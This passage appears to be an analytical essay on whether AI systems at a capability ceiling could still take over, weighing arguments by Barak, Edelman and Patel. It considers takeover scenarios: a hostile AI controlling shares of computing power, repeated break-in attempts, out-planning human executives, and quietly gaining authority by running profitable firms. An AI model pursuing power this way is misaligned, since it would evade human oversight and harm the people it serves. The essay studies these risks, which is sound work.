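If AI systems differed only slightly because they were near a ceiling, the better one would still be valuable to anyone in a contest where many small gains and losses add up. Financial markets are the clearest example, because a trading firm makes thousands of bets. Companies that bid against each other for advertising space or small contracts are in a similar position, as are states in a long conflict made up of many skirmishes, such as drone duels or attempts to jam each other's radios, if no single one is decisive. This is a problem for the argument that AI systems would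 become commodities, since a trader may pay a great deal for a difference that an office worker would not notice.

The calculation fails if the encounters aren't independent. Suppose the 1,001 encounters belong to seven campaigns of 143 each, and the same side wins every encounter in a campaign, perhaps because its plan exploits a blind spot in the other side's model. Then there are only seven independent contests, and the better side's chance of winning the majority falls from 90% to 54%. Copies of one model often share blind spots, so real conflicts between AI systems could be closer to this case than to the table.

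A small advantage also has little effect on a single decisive event, such as one battle that ends a war. It may not last through a thousand encounters either, because the losing side can study the winner or buy the same system. Traders on prediction markets have already found that easy profits disappear as competitors arrive. And much of the economy isn't a contest, so a small advantage doesn't matter when, for example, two models both file a tax return correctly.

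### A hostile AI with the same engine

Boaz Barak argued in 2023 that a hostile AI agent might not have any intelligence that others lacked, so the common fear of one superintelligent AI that nobody can stop need not come true. He compares a pretrained model to a forklift, which supplies strength but has no destination until someone drives it. In his view, the pretrained model has no goals, and further training gives an agent its aims. People could build many agents with different aims on the same "intelligence engine". Someone could still build a malicious agent, but it would have no automatic advantage over the others, or over people who used the engine to defend themselves.

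This argument is strongest at a ceiling. While ability is rising, the newest AI is the most likely to surprise its developers, and for weeks or months nobody outside the company has anything as good. At a ceiling, last year's model would be as able as this year's, and defenders would have had time to install it widely. They could also have better access than the public. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.2, to verified organisations in areas such as cybersecurity.

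If all AI systems were equally able, the number of copies each side could run would still matter. If a hostile AI controlled 1% of the world's computing power and the defenders controlled the other 99%, the defenders would produce about 16 times as much by the same formula. If it controlled 40%, perhaps because it was already running much of the economy when it turned hostile, they would produce only 1.3 times as much. Both figures assume that the defenders cooperate, which rival states and companies might not do.

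Even a large advantage in output may not be enough for defenders, because an attacker can choose where to strike and may need to succeed only once. If each attempt to break into a network has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. If the defenders use their own AI to halve the chance per attempt, the attacker still has a 39% chance.

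AI systems that used the same model could also share its defects. Reinforcement learning now affects what a model can do as well as how it behaves, so goals and intelligence are harder to separate than they were when Barak wrote. If that training gave one copy a dangerous aim, the defenders' copies might have it too. Defenders would be safer with several models that different companies had trained in different ways, even if some were slightly less able.

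### Whether an AI could out-plan people

In an earlier essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Any advantage the AI executive had would have to come from long-term strategy, since both firms have equally good AI for everything else. Barak and Edelman think this advantage would be small because chance events and other people's decisions interfere more the further ahead anyone plans, until an elaborate forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.

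They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software, and long-term if nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until years after it begins. They expect AI to be far more useful for short-term goals, so they see a contest between people with short-term AI and a long-term AI as fairly even. Even impressive recent projects are short-term by this definition. Business Today describes how Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, but anyone could test the result by starting a laptop.

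As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average as young men. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, but the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly. But like the Swedish study of top earners, this comparison shows who gets the job, not how much better a more intelligent person would do it. Barak and Edelman reply that companies paying such salaries would hire more intelligent executives if that brought large gains. That is reasonable, but boards may find it hard to tell which executives caused a company's success.

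A long-term goal also doesn't require a long-term forecast. Like the operator of the chemical plant, who corrects the temperature every morning, an AI could pursue power by looking for an opportunity each day and adjusting when something went wrong. People with AI advisers can do the same, so this approach doesn't give the hostile side an advantage in foresight, though that side may have an advantage in speed. If a human executive needs an hour to approve what an AI executive decides in a minute, the AI firm can make 60 adjustments for every one its rival makes.

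Barak and Edelman's own example of chess fits poorly with their argument. They note that teams of people and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer helps. Companies, unlike chess, have unclear rules and goals, and people may remain useful for deciding what to aim at. But how long they remain useful depends on AI's ability, and the unpredictability of the world doesn't settle that question.

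### Authority and trust

Patel doubts that intelligence brings power. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, powerful people owe their position mainly to authority and trust, which get many others to work with them. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate. Training an AI to write excellent code does not give it that kind of acceptance.

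A commenter on Patel's essay objects that intelligence can be essential to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Someone with an IQ of 70, for example, is very unlikely to become president. A human leader also has to persuade other people to cooperate, whereas an AI can copy itself and share its memories among the copies, so it can start with a large organisation that already shares its aims. The copies would still need electricity, chips and access to other people's systems, which the AI would have to buy, steal or be trusted with.

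Patel thinks automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways than one AI is to outthink the world. This could happen even if AI ability hit a ceiling, because firms run by AI could win on cost and speed without being more intelligent than their human rivals. Owners would probably give the AI systems more authority as the firms became more profitable. An AI with hostile aims could then gain much of the power it needed by doing its job well, long before it had to defeat anyone.
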